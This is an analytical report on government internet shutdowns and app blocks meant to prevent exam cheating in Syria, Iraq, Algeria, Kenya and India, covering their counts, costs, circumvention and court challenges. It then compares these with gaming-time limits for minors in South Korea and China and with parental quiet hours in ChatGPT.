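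In 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, Syria's new authorities kept the practice but ordered cuts only to mobile networks. *Shutdown season* (Belson, 2025) quotes an official statement that the blackout would apply near exam centres and "within the narrowest possible geographical and timeframe", while students were in the exam halls. Landline phones and internet would stay on, and the government promised users compensation. It also said it had studied alternatives but could not introduce any in time.

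The cuts were shorter in 2025. On 24 June, mobile service was off for 45 minutes, from 8:15 to 9:00, compared with five hours on the first exam day of 2024. But the scheduled cut on 21 July lasted two and three-quarter hours, until 11:00.

The cuts may not have stayed close to the exam centres. The Internet Society (2025) measured a considerable fall in national traffic on 24 June. Belson found that the number of IP addresses Syria announced fell only partly, as expected with landlines still working. Together, these findings suggest a mobile blackout over much of the country, or at least its largest cities, which would have left people who connect only by mobile phone with no internet access.

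The new policy also changes which kind of cheating the cut can stop. A full internet cut from six in the morning can keep a leaked paper from spreading before the exam. A mobile cut from 8:15, when candidates are already inside, mainly stops them from using a hidden phone to contact a helper or a chatbot. The official wording covers cellular communications in general, so the mobile cut probably stopped ordinary calls too, which an internet cut would not. But a leaked paper could now circulate until 8:15, and a helper outside the hall could still find answers over a landline connection, though not send them to a candidate's phone.

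### Counting exam shutdowns

The number of exam shutdowns depends heavily on what counts as one shutdown. The digital rights organisation Access Now (2025) counted 51 separate cuts in Iraq in 2025, 35 nationwide and 16 regional. Access Now's *KeepItOn 2025 Internet Shutdowns Report* (2026) lists six for the same year because it counts each exam period once, however many mornings it includes. Access Now uses this method to record how often a government decides to use shutdowns.

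The Internet Society counts individual cuts. Kreitem (2025), in *Iraq and Syria Account for 85 Percent of Exam-Related Internet Shutdowns*, reports 75 exam-related cuts worldwide in 2023 and 83 in 2024. Iraq had 46 of the 2024 cuts, down from 55 the year before. If Iraq and Syria together had 85% of the 83, or about 71, Syria had about 25. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre later revised the 2024 total to 85 after an audit and added figures for 2019 and 2025. The counts by exam period come from Access Now's *Tell MENA authorities* for 2024 and *Tell governments* (2026) for 2025.

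| Year | Individual cuts (Internet Society) | Exam shutdowns counted by exam period (Access Now) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 | – |
| 2023 | 75 | – |
| 2024 | 83, later revised to 85 | At least 16, in seven countries |
| 2025 | 59 | 11, in six countries |

Both series fell in 2025. Syria probably accounts for much of the drop in individual cuts, because Access Now counted only 11 there, down from roughly 25 in 2024. Iraq showed no obvious improvement.

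None of these totals is exact. Access Now's figures for 2025 add up to 66 cuts in Iraq, Syria and Sudan alone, more than the 59 the Internet Society counted worldwide. Some of the difference may come from mornings when Baghdad and the Kurdistan Region both cut the internet, which one organisation could count as one shutdown and another as two. For Syria that summer, Cloudflare reported nine cuts and Access Now reported 11.

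The three Iraqi timetables for 2026 list 31 exams, and the Kurdistan Region planned five more cuts. Ohlsen mentions only three cuts in Iraq between April and June, but the article summarizes notable events, and the Internet Society has entries for other mornings in those months. Ohlsen also lists ten cuts of about three and a half hours each in Sudan between 13 and 23 April. The article mentions none in Syria, where exams usually take place in June and July, but it does not cover that whole season.

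### The case for a shutdown, and how well it holds up

The governments' argument is stronger than their critics usually admit. People need the internet to share a leaked paper through messaging apps, so a full shutdown affects nearly everyone who would send or receive it. The shutdown only needs to delay the leak briefly, because a photograph of the paper loses its value once the candidates are inside without their phones. Even if the paper still leaks, the shutdown may limit it to a few dozen people instead of many thousands. The harm can be large, as in Algeria, where a leak in 2016 led to half a million students retaking an exam.

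A shutdown that starts at six can stop a leak from spreading only if the exam paper has not leaked before then. If an official or a printer sends out a photo the previous evening, candidates can save it to their phones, and the shutdown will make no difference to them. It might even help them, because teachers and exam officials would find it harder to learn of the leak and warn each other before the exam began.

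Candidates can also cheat without the internet. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre point to phone calls through small earpieces and to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi links between nearby devices. These methods are slower or reach fewer people. A caller can dictate ten questions to a friend, but cannot send them to a whole city before the doors close. These methods are better suited to helping one candidate in the exam hall, which a shutdown that ends at 7:30 can't prevent anyway.

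After Syria's 2025 exams, its education ministry announced that it had uncovered organised cheating in three exam centres in Latakia, where groups used small earphones, wireless devices and mobile phones with advanced transmitters. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) suggests that the ministry published this to justify the focus on mobile networks. The announcement could equally be evidence that this focus was unjustified, since the ministry credits close monitoring for the discovery and the groups had apparently gone ahead despite the announced cuts. In its statement, the ministry doesn't say whether their equipment worked while the mobile networks were off.

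Exam papers have leaked in countries that used shutdowns. In Sudan in 2021, the Islamic studies exam leaked although the internet was off from 8 to 11 a.m. on exam days, and the authorities had to hold it again on 3 July. This case and others in Jordan and Algeria show that shutdowns sometimes fail. They are not enough to support Cupler's broader conclusion that shutdowns do not prevent cheating, because they cannot show how many papers would have leaked, or how widely, if the internet had stayed on.

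*Tell governments* states that there is no evidence that exam shutdowns work. Access Now campaigns against shutdowns, so it has no reason to look hard for such evidence. But the governments have a strong reason to produce it, and they hold the exam results. Their announcements give the purpose of the cuts without estimating how much cheating they prevent.

Iraq could probably measure how its shutdowns affect cheating. Widespread cheating leaves traces in exam results, such as unusually high marks or many candidates in one hall giving the same wrong answers. The ministry could compare these traces between exams with a 90-minute cut, exams with a 50-minute cut, and any exam where the planned cut did not happen. A single missed cut would not settle the question. A better test would leave the internet on during randomly chosen exams, although every candidate would need to sit an equally secure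 paper for the comparison to be fair.

### Measures with a measured effect

Researchers have been able to evaluate other measures because governments introduced them in some places before others. *From Cheating to Learning* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020) studies Indonesia's move from paper to computers in its national school exams. With computer-based testing, there is no printed paper to photograph on the way to the school. Neighbouring pupils can also be given different questions from a large bank, so a single list of answers is of little use.

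Indonesian schools switched from paper over several years, so the researchers could compare changes in marks at schools that had just switched with those at schools still using paper. Marks fell by about 0.4 standard deviations after the switch. If marks follow a bell curve, a drop that size would move a pupil from the middle of the old distribution to about the 34th percentile.

Pupils' unfamiliarity with computers could explain some of that fall, but marks fell most in schools whose earlier answer patterns had suggested cheating, which unfamiliarity alone can't easily explain. Marks later rose again, perhaps because pupils and teachers who could no longer rely on cheating put more work into learning.

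Bribery and collusion were a serious problem in Romania's school-leaving exam, sometimes involving the teachers supervising it. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) examined a campaign that combined cameras in exam centres with credible threats of punishment. Some counties installed the cameras in 2011 and the rest in 2012, which again made a comparison possible.

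Nationally, the pass rate fell from more than 80% in 2009 to less than half in 2011. The cameras alone can't explain that drop, because penalties and other conditions changed everywhere at the same time. Comparing counties isolates the effect of the cameras better, and results fell further in counties that used them. Marks also became a better guide to students' ability. However, the gap between poor and better-off students widened, and poor students became less likely to get into elite universities.

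Both studies measure cheating indirectly, through marks, but they have a comparison group and an estimate of the effect. The measures they examine also address somewhat different problems from a shutdown. Cameras in the hall would not stop a paper from leaking overnight, but computer-based testing would, and the system that Iraq's minister promised sounds closest to that. Computer-based testing needs computers, electricity and reliable servers in every exam centre, which would be expensive and difficult in both Iraq and Syria.

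Encrypted delivery is a cheaper step in that direction. The ministry sends each centre a locked file and releases the key shortly before the exam, which leaves much less time for leaks. Access Now reports that Syria's education ministry adopted such a system in 2021. According to SMEX (2024), a Lebanese digital rights group, the education minister also promised that year to keep the internet on during exams. The cuts continued. Perhaps the system did not reach every centre, or the ministry did not trust it to prevent leaks on its own.

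### What a morning offline costs

Two public calculators estimate the economic cost of a shutdown. The NetBlocks cost tool bases its estimate on the size of the economy, the share of it that depends on the internet, and the length of the shutdown. The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator uses a statistical model of earlier shutdowns to estimate the effects on economic output, jobs, and foreign investment.

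The first approach is easy to follow with round numbers. Suppose Iraq's economy produces $250 billion a year, which is close to recent estimates. That is about $28.5 million an hour, or $42.8 million in 90 minutes. If 3% of this activity depends on the internet and the cut removes 87% of traffic, the loss is:

**$42.8 million × 0.03 × 0.87 ≈ $1.1 million**

The 3% is an assumption, and the estimated loss is proportional to it. At 1% the loss would be about $0.4 million, and at 6% about $2.2 million. The calculation also treats six in the morning as an average hour, although most shops and offices are closed then, and it counts every delayed transaction as lost. Someone who can't pay a bill at seven will usually pay it at eight, so the true loss in sales could be much smaller.

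*Iraq’s Internet Shutdowns Are Failing Students and Blocking Access to Reproductive Care* quotes a NetLoss estimate of about $1.4 million for one day of shutdown in Iraq. The cost of a shorter cut depends on what "one day" means. If the figure describes 24 hours offline, a 90-minute cut costs $87,500 and a 50-minute cut about $49,000. If it describes any day with a shutdown, however short, the full $1.4 million applies. Shutdowns for the 31 exams in the 2026 timetables would cost about $2.1 million in total on the first reading and $43 million on the second.

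Estimates for different countries are no more consistent. Cupler cites a figure of $5.7 million a day for Sudan, four times the NetLoss figure for Iraq, although Sudan's economy is far smaller. Either at least one of these figures is badly wrong or they measure different things. The calculators show that a shutdown has a cost and that a longer one costs more, but a ministry can't use them to predict whether a particular morning will cost $100,000 or $1 million.

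Some of the most serious harm would barely change either calculator's estimate. Cupler describes a Sudanese app that connected patients with nearby hospitals and received most of its ambulance requests in the morning. During the exam shutdowns, people had to phone instead. Waiting times grew, and the company lost about 20% of its customers because they couldn't get through. Its lost revenue would be a tiny part of the national economy, but some of those callers presumably needed an ambulance urgently.

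Nearly everyone these shutdowns harm is not taking an exam. If a million of Iraq's 47 million people sat an exam on the same morning, about 98% of the population would not be involved. The Chinese locks also affected mostly people who weren't taking exams, but those people could still use maps, messages and hospital websites.

Shutdowns may also make further shutdowns more likely, in the same country or in neighbouring ones. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre looked at countries with no previous shutdown in their data. In years after a bordering country had a shutdown, 9.5% of these countries recorded their first, compared with about 1% in other years. The figures cover shutdowns for any reason, and neighbours often share wars and political crises, so the difference doesn't prove that governments copy each other. Exam shutdowns would still be easy to copy, because they are short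 and have a published timetable and a purpose that few parents would object to.

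## Blocking apps and regional networks during exams in Algeria, Kenya and India

A government can try to keep exam papers off people's phones without taking the whole country offline. Algeria has moved from national shutdowns to blocking selected messaging apps. Kenya has blocked only Telegram, whose public channels can each reach thousands of subscribers. Indian states have cut mobile data during recruitment exams while leaving fixed lines on. These measures disrupt less per hour than the Iraqi cuts, but they give cheats more ways to get around them.

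### How an operator blocks one app

Because connections are encrypted, an operator has to recognise an app by its addresses or by the names it sends in the open.

When a phone opens a website, it first gets the site's IP address from a look-up service, usually one run by the network operator. The operator can block the site by returning a false address. This costs the operator little and affects only that site, but users can get around the block by choosing another look-up service in their settings. It also has no effect on apps with their servers' addresses built in, such as Telegram.

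Next, the phone connects to the address and sends an opening message, which usually includes the site's name in readable form. Inspection equipment can detect the name and drop the connection without blocking other sites at the same address. But Telegram's app uses its own protocol, so the equipment would have to recognise its traffic some other way.

The operator can also discard everything sent to a list of IP addresses. This blocks apps as well as websites, but an app may still connect through an address missing from the list. Blocking an address that also serves other companies makes their sites unreachable too, as happened with the football blocks in Spain.

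The disruption to other services depends on which app is blocked. Telegram has its own IP addresses, so blocking them does little harm to other services. Google runs many products on shared infrastructure, and other companies' websites rely on its log-in and maps, so blocking one Google product can break services unrelated to exams. A VPN gets past all these blocking methods.

### Algeria's return to narrower blocks

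Algeria began by blocking only social media. In June 2016, tens of thousands of students (half a million by other accounts) retook part of the baccalaureate after details of the papers spread online through social media. The authorities blocked Facebook, Twitter and other social media during the resit, according to the Reuters report *Algeria blocks Facebook, Twitter to stop exam cheats* (The Express Tribune, 2016). An official source said the aim was to protect students from false papers, which can cause panic even when nothing has leaked.

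National shutdowns followed, and Techweez's *Algeria Shutdown the Internet, Again, To Curb Exam Cheating* (2018) shows that they had become routine within two years. By 2023 the method had changed again. The published timetable still listed two cuts a day from 11 to 15 June (8 a.m. to noon and 2 to 5 p.m.), or 35 hours in all. But OONI's tests, which the Internet Society cites, suggested that Algeria was blocking particular web services while leaving the underlying connections up.

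From abroad, the blocking looked much like a shutdown. A few large services carry most of a country's traffic, so blocking them causes a steep drop even if thousands of smaller sites still work. The Internet Society noted that Google also recorded less traffic from Algeria from 12 to 16 June. The block may have affected Google's services directly, or people may have stopped using their phones when their usual apps failed.

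Algeria's education minister had said there would be no shutdown during the 2024 exams, according to media reports. But on 9 June, the first exam day, Cloudflare and IODA recorded a fall in internet traffic from 8 a.m. to 1 p.m. (Internet Society, 2024). The disruption returned on each of the four remaining exam days. Operators appeared to be blocking only selected sites, but the Internet Society still classed it as a national shutdown.

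Algeria's clearest improvement came in 2025. Access Now reports that the government blocked specific messaging apps during exam hours and that many people noticed little or nothing. Its 2026 campaign page names WhatsApp and Telegram among the apps that Algeria and Jordan block. The evidence for how little people noticed comes from user reports, without traffic figures. It also suggests that the block may have had little effect on some of the people trying to cheat.

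There is little public data on blocking during the 2026 baccalaureate, which Access Now's calendar listed for 7 to 11 June. This doesn't show that Algeria has stopped the practice, because a block on two messaging apps might hardly be visible in national traffic data.

### Kenya's block on Telegram

Kenya's secondary school exam, the KCSE, takes place each autumn. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, reported that Telegram was inaccessible for 16 days in November 2023 after it emerged that people were sharing exam papers on it. The Communications Authority, Kenya's telecoms regulator, did not confirm that it had ordered the block.

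Tech-ish's *Telegram Blocked Again in Kenya Amid KCSE Exams* (2024) describes a leaked letter dated 31 October 2024, in which the authority told Safaricom, Airtel, Telkom and Jamii to suspend Telegram from 7 to 10 a.m. and from 1 to 4 p.m., Monday to Friday, until 22 November. The authority claimed in the letter that other platforms had acted against misuse while Telegram had not responded.

The letter set the hours but apparently left the method to the operators. OONI, whose volunteers test websites and apps from their own connections, found large differences between networks:

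| Network | November 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safaricom | Dropped connections to Telegram's websites after the opening message; no address block on the app's servers | Blocked the websites and all but two of the tested app servers by IP address, often outside exam hours |
| Airtel | Dropped connections to the websites after the opening message | No clear finding |
| Jambonet | Gave a false address for the main website; blocked all tested app servers, including at weekends | Blocked the web version and all tested app servers by IP address; app servers during exam hours only |
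| Jamii | No clear finding | Apparently reset connections to the web version; few measurements |

The order covered 30 of the 168 hours in a week, so a block that an operator never lifts lasts 5.6 times as long as intended. On one of Safaricom's networks, the 2024 block on Telegram's website continued at night and through the weekends. Yachmeneva (2025) recorded in *Kenya blocked Telegram during the KCSE 2024 exams* that the web version stayed blocked on Safaricom until 29 November, a week after the order expired. Jambonet switched its app block on and off with the exam timetable that year, so keeping to the hours was technically possible.

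OONI notes that Safaricom customers might still have been able to use Telegram through the two open servers. Its test can't show whether they could, because it only opens a connection and doesn't exchange any Telegram messages, and an operator could let the connection open and then cut it off.

Telegram users in Kenya reported that they needed a VPN to reach the app. In KICTANet's *Telegram Blocked in Kenya* (2024), a post on the mailing list of a Kenyan technology policy network, the Tatua Digital Resilience Centre confirmed that Telegram was unreachable without one. Someone posting to the same list in 2023 had reported the same problem and asked why the government blocked only Telegram. Neither post gives any numbers, and there seem to be no public figures on VPN demand during the exam blocks in Kenya, Algeria or India. It is therefore unknown how many people used VPNs to regain access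 to a blocked app.

There is better data on another way round the block, which is to switch mobile operators. Tech-ish's *It's Happening Again* (2025) reports that when the third block began on 3 November 2025, NetBlocks found Telegram completely unreachable on Safaricom, but 42–45% of tests on Airtel succeeded. A writer for Android Kenya (2025) also found that Telegram failed on a Safaricom Wi-Fi connection and worked on Airtel. Many people in Kenya own SIM cards from more than one operator, so they can switch easily.

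Even the partial block on Airtel was probably less effective than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 0.44 probability of success, about 90% of users would get through within four attempts. If only some servers were blocked, the app might connect to an open one automatically.

Businesses and civil society groups that had nothing to do with the exam also lost access to Telegram. They could still use other messaging apps, websites and digital payments, so the harm was much smaller than in a national shutdown. But a business that moved to WhatsApp could reach its Telegram customers there only if they moved too.

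### The Kenyan court order and what followed

In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the Communications Authority, Safaricom and Airtel not to start any internet shutdown until it had heard a suit by civil society groups. Capital FM's *CA, Safaricom, Airtel barred from initiating internet shutdown in GenZ demo suit* (2025) reports that the petitioners cited the Telegram blocks of 2023 and 2024, and OONI supplied its measurements as evidence. According to The Standard, the order by Justice Bahati Mwamuye also covered restrictions on individual apps and websites. It barred only "unlawful" restrictions, so an authority could still argue that a particular block is legal.

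The order did not stop the blocks. Six weeks later, on 25 June 2025, Telegram's web services became unreachable on at least three Kenyan networks during anti-government protests, as documented in *Kenya blocked Telegram amid anti-government protests* (Yachmeneva and Xynou, 2025). Neither the operators nor the government explained the legal basis for the exam block that followed in November 2025, according to Tech-ish.

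Tech-ish argues that the exam blocks gave the state practice in silencing dissent. The events of June 2025 fit that argument, since they involved the same app and some of the same networks, but they don't prove it. A government that wanted to block Telegram during a protest could have done so without first blocking it for exams. Still, once operators have a working block, they can reuse it with little effort.

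There seems to have been no fourth block during the 2026 exam. This is only weak evidence of a policy change, since the authorities did not publicly announce the earlier blocks. A record 1,048,355 candidates had registered by the time the main papers began on 2 November, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

For that exam, the national exams council planned to fit remotely monitored smart padlocks to all the containers that hold the papers, after using them in 250 centres in 2025 (Kihaki, *How KNEC plans to stop cheating in 2026 exams*). A padlock can keep people from reaching a paper to photograph it, without disrupting Telegram for its users. It can't stop an official from photographing a paper after opening the container at the proper time, and Nyaundi, in *KCSE 2026*, reports that cheating remained a problem despite the tighter security.

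### Mobile cuts in Assam

Assam, a state in north-east India, cut off mobile data in 24 districts on 21 and 28 August 2022 while candidates sat exams for about 30,000 government jobs. Each day had two cuts of two hours. Fixed-line broadband stayed on.

The state's lawyer told the Gauhati High Court that earlier leaks by mobile phone had forced Assam to cancel recruitment exams, that the data cut was a last resort, and that switching off data only around exam centres was not technically feasible. But the state planned no cut for another exam on 11 September. Unless that exam was much less vulnerable, that decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that the exams could not go ahead safely without a cut.

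Jordan's telecoms regulator said in 2025 that it had used a more local method, blocking nine messaging apps on a few mobile masts near exam centres for about 90 minutes a day while calls and text messages still worked. This would have been harder in Assam, where one exam in 2024 used 2,305 centres. Using the method around all of them might have affected most of the state's towns anyway.

The cuts grew in 2024. On 15 September, when 1,123,204 candidates were due to sit an exam, Assam cut mobile data in 28 of its 35 districts for three and a half hours. Two weeks later it cut mobile data in all 35 districts for eight hours, according to the Internet Society (2024). The number of eligible candidates had fallen by about a third, to 734,080 (The Tribune, *Assam suspends internet services for written recruitment exam*), but the disruption, measured as districts multiplied by hours, nearly tripled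 from 98 to 280.

The Internet Society reproduced a social media post whose writer claimed that the 15 September exam paper had leaked before the internet went off at 10 a.m. That may be why the next cut started earlier, at 8:30, though nobody seems to have confirmed the leak.

A third cut, on 27 October, also covered the whole state and lasted seven and a half hours. In posts collected by the Internet Society, residents complained that they couldn't book taxis and that small traders were losing digital payments. Broadband still worked, but it was little help because most Indians go online mainly by phone.

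### What the Indian courts required

Indian courts judge internet shutdowns by proportionality. Broadly, a government that restricts a basic right needs a legitimate aim and must show that a milder measure would not achieve it. In *Anuradha Bhasin* (2020), the Supreme Court applied this standard to shutdowns and required governments to publish their orders so that people could challenge them.

The Calcutta High Court applied the test strictly in March 2022, when West Bengal cut mobile internet during school exams. The Swaddle quotes its finding that the order "lacks proper reasoning" and did not show that alternatives were unavailable or unsuitable. But the Internet Society (2022) reports that the court closed the case by saying it hoped the state would follow the rules in future, so the judgment set a standard but did not forbid further shutdowns.

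The Gauhati High Court was more lenient five months later. In Shyam (2022), *Raju Prosad Sarma vs State Of Assam*, the judge called the use of mobile cuts against cheating a serious issue that might need deeper examination, and gave the state four weeks to respond. He refused to suspend the order in the meantime because the next exam was two days away and a late change could disrupt it. The decision left open whether the cut was proportionate. A short restriction can escape review in this way, since it may end before a court has heard the evidence.

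A case in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand came closest to producing a ruling on how narrow a shutdown must be. The state ordered mobile data shut off from 8 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on 21 and 22 September 2024. On the first day the High Court declined to intervene, because fixed lines still worked and nothing suggested that essential services had suffered. The state then extended the second day's shutdown to fixed lines.

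In *Rajendra Krishna versus The State of Jharkhand* (2024), the Jharkhand High Court called the extension of the shutdown to fixed connections "a fraud played on this Court" and ordered the operators to restore those connections. A senior official said the extension followed intelligence received around midnight about a plan to disrupt the exams, including over broadband. But one operator had already texted a customer about the full shutdown at 7:45 the evening before. The judges found no facts in the official file to support the extension. They barred any further exam shutdown in the state without the court's permission while the case was pending.

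In 2022 India's Supreme Court asked the central government to explain its protocol for internet shutdowns during exams, after the digital rights group SFLC.in petitioned against cuts in five states. The group's lawyer said that state governments were not publishing their orders, according to Scroll.in's *Supreme Court seeks Centre's response on protocol for internet shutdowns during examinations*. Careers360's *Rajasthan* (2023) reports that the court refused an urgent hearing on new cuts in Rajasthan in March 2023. SFLC.in's petition does not appear to have led to a final ruling.

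Neither the Gauhati order nor the Jharkhand order cites any estimate of how much cheating a mobile internet shutdown prevents. Without one, a judge can weigh the disruption against the importance of a fair exam, but not against the benefit of the shutdown.

### India's Telegram block of June 2026

India's central government blocked Telegram nationwide on 16 June 2026, five days before a medical entrance exam with more than two million candidates. The exam was a repeat because the authorities had scrapped the first one over an alleged leak (The Express Tribune, *India blocks Telegram before retest exam to curb cheating*, 2026). Mobile and internet operators blocked the service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores (IANS, *India Blocks Telegram for NEET Exam Fraud Prevention*, 2026). Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but leaves it on phones that already have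 it.

The National Testing Agency, which runs the exam, said that targeted action against misuse had not been enough. Many of the channels were selling fraudulent access to the exam, and a block may work better against such sellers than against a real leak. A seller needs an audience, may have spent months building one on Telegram, and would find it difficult to move it to another app in under a week. Anyone with a real paper can forward it at once.

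Constantin (2026), in *India blocks Telegram until 22 June over medical exam-cheating rackets*, reports that the government separately ordered Telegram to disable message editing. IANS gives the end date of that order as 30 June. The agency said people were using edits to fabricate evidence of leaks. A channel can post a harmless message before the exam and replace it with the real questions afterwards. The message keeps its original time, so the questions seem to have leaked in advance.

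This restricts a capability for a set time in a set place. Its dates suit its purpose because the trick works only once the real questions are known, so the restriction matters most after the exam, when the block on the whole app was due to end. Only Telegram can enforce it, and Telegram can identify Indian users only by clues such as their phone numbers and IP addresses.

### Cost and effect compared

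Narrower shutdowns reduced disruption, but by less than one would expect from the orders. The reduction was largest in Algeria in 2025, when many people noticed nothing. In Kenya everything except Telegram kept working, but Safaricom's block lasted far beyond the ordered hours. India's mobile cuts spared people with fixed lines but helped everyone else much less.

How much of its effect a block loses depends on the kind of cheating. Blocking one app is a poor defence against a leaked paper, because a single person who still has access can copy it to everyone else. Suppose only 5% of candidates can still reach Telegram, through a VPN or another operator. If access is spread at random, a WhatsApp group of 50 candidates has a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The block may therefore stop 95% of candidates from opening the Telegram channel and still leave most of them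 with the paper, because it spreads so easily through other apps. The block can still slow the leak, which matters if the exam starts in half an hour.

A mobile data cut is more effective inside the exam hall, where a candidate without a Wi-Fi password can't get around it by changing apps or turning on a VPN. It is weak against a paper that leaks before the exam, as in Syria.

Officials are also tempted to widen a narrow cut because it leaves gaps. Algeria went from blocking social media to cutting off internet access across the whole country. Assam expanded its shutdown from 28 districts to 35 in two weeks, and Jharkhand extended its own overnight from mobile data to every kind of connection. Algeria later reversed course, perhaps under pressure from campaigners and businesses. Its education minister has said that the government would adopt alternatives to shutdowns and blocking if they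 did not harm businesses and traders.

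## Playing-time limits for minors in South Korea and China, and quiet hours in ChatGPT

A game company or chatbot provider can apply a time restriction only to the people it is meant for, as long as it knows who they are, whereas a network operator cuts off everyone in the area. Asian governments have tried to limit the hours of online gaming since 2003, when Thailand introduced a night curfew. South Korea and China later applied limits only to minors, and in September 2025 OpenAI let parents set similar limits on ChatGPT.

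| Restriction | Who it covers | When they can use the service | Evidence of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2011–2021 | Under-16s | 6 a.m. to midnight | National identity number |
| China, from November 2019 | Under-18s | 1.5 hours a day (3 on public holidays), between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. | Identity document |
| China, from September 2021 | Under-18s | 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays | Identity document, sometimes with a face check |
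| ChatGPT quiet hours, from September 2025 | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Any time outside a window the parent chooses | Stated or estimated age |

### South Korea's midnight ban

South Korea's late-night gaming ban, nicknamed the Cinderella law, took effect on 20 November 2011. Every South Korean has a resident registration number that begins with their date of birth, so a game company that asked for this number at sign-up could disconnect anyone under 16 at midnight. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, a medical review, traces the law to concern about suicides, internet crime and an estimated one million compulsive players.

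The number showed its owner's age, not necessarily the player's, and some children used stolen numbers to keep playing after midnight. The law also left out mobile games and most console games. This gap was small in 2011, when the main worry was online computer games, but it grew as more people played on phones.

There is little sign that South Korea's midnight ban worked. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) mention an analysis of South Korean survey data which suggested that the ban had not reduced playing time. They add that such data may be inaccurate because people often misjudge how long they play. Korean surveys also show at most a very small gain in sleep, which a midnight ban should have affected most directly.

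The ban also caused overblocking. In 2021 Microsoft moved Minecraft to an account system that admitted only adults in South Korea, because it had no way to disconnect only under-16s at midnight. A game popular with young children was about to be closed to them all day. In August 2021 the government announced that it would repeal the law, partly because players had moved to mobile games and partly to let families decide. It kept a separate scheme that lets parents or children ask a game company to block play during hours they choose.

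### China's limits of 2019 and 2021

China tightened its limits as South Korea was giving up its own. The 2019 rules allowed minors 10.5 hours of play in an ordinary week, and the 2021 rules cut this to three hours. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* describes how companies enforce the limits. Each player registers with an identity document, and guest accounts give only limited access. When a minor's time is up, the game logs the player out and blocks new log-ins until the next permitted period.

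The 2021 rules are stricter than the 2019 rules and easier to enforce. Under the 2019 daily allowance, each company had to count each child's minutes separately, so a child who had used up 90 minutes in one company's games could presumably start again in another's. Companies don't need to count minutes under a fixed hour, because every game closes to minors at nine. Wang notes that the fixed hour may also have made games more sociable, since friends now know when they can all play together.

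Real-name registration can't show who is holding the phone, so Tencent, China's largest games company, added face checks. From July 2021, it asked some people playing late at night on adults' accounts to show their face to the camera, and treated anyone who refused or failed as a minor. This makes a borrowed identity number much less useful, but a willing parent can still pass the check and hand the phone back.

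The checks affect far more adults than children. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2020. Every adult player still has to register an identity document, and some also have to go through face checks.

### What the Zendle study found

Zendle and colleagues tested whether the 2019 limits had reduced heavy play. Their data came from Unity, which makes software that developers use to build games and record how long people play them. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in more than a million games in mainland China, from 11 weeks before the limits began on 1 November 2019 to 11 weeks after. The researchers ended the period in mid-January 2020 to keep the pandemic from distorting the results. They classed a player profile as heavy in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days.

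Heavy play became slightly more common. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in the weeks before the limits and 0.88% in the weeks after, a 14% increase in the odds. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds would matter in practice. Belgium, Poland, Sweden and several other countries had larger increases over the same weeks, so the study does not suggest that the limits caused the increase.

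A second analysis followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks. It included profiles that played from China before November and seemed to be abroad afterwards, as they would if the player had started using a VPN. Heavy play did not fall in this group either. The researchers also found that the share of heavy profiles rose from 0.44% to 0.59% in the weeks around the stricter limits of September 2021.

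The main weakness of the study is that Unity's data contain no ages. Suppose that minors made up 6.4% of the heavy profiles, in line with Tencent's figure for playing time. If every one of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall share would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%:

**0.77% × (1 − 0.064) ≈ 0.72%**

That change is too small to notice, because even before the limits, the odds of heavy play were more than 50% higher in the busiest week than in the quietest. The limits could have halved heavy play overall only if minors had made up at least half of the heavy players. Their true share may have been higher than 6.4%, because Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 limits and comes from a company that says it enforced them, but it is unlikely to have been close to half.

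The data include nearly 2.5 billion profiles, more than China's population, so many players must have had several. Someone who split five hours a day among three games might not have counted as a heavy player in any of them.

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't include players' ages, but they still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. The study doesn't justify that much confidence. It provides good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy play among users of these games as a whole, but one would expect that result whether or not the limits worked on minors.

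Unity's data come mainly from small developers, which are less able than Tencent to check identities and less likely to attract a regulator's attention. If minors moved from large companies' games to small developers' games, Unity's figures could rise while minors' total playing time fell. The researchers suggest this shift as one possible explanation, along with adults lending their accounts to children.

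### Evidence that minors did play less

Industry figures are more favourable to the limits. According to 2022 data that Wang cites, the share of minors who played for less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose from 67.76% to 75.49% once the 2021 rules were in full effect. Games companies had a strong interest in showing progress, since the government had repeatedly stopped approving new games. Yet even on these figures, about 25% of minors still played for at least the three hours that the rules allow in an ordinary week, down from about 32%. Some of them may have done so legally, in offline games or in weeks with a public holiday.

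Wang's study is independent of the industry and, unlike Zendle and colleagues' study, records participants' ages. It uses a national household survey to compare high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 or 19, before and after the 2021 limits. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra fall among the minors is due to the limits. Relative to the older students, minors' daily internet use fell by about 56 minutes, from an average of 259 minutes, and the share who played games fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58%. The share who played every day fell by 8 or 9 points, from 24%, though that estimate is less certain.

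The direction of the change in gaming time is more reliable than its size. The fall of 56 minutes looks too large for the limits alone to explain. Wang calculates that full compliance would have reduced a typical student's gaming by 48 minutes a day, and many students did not comply. Other versions of the analysis give a fall as small as 42 minutes, while a footnote gives 77. The survey also relies on what students report, and those who play illegally on a parent's account may not admit it.

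Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar result among adolescents in rural China in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*. According to Wang's summary, the adolescents' weekly smartphone gaming time fell substantially, with no sign that they had switched to offline games.

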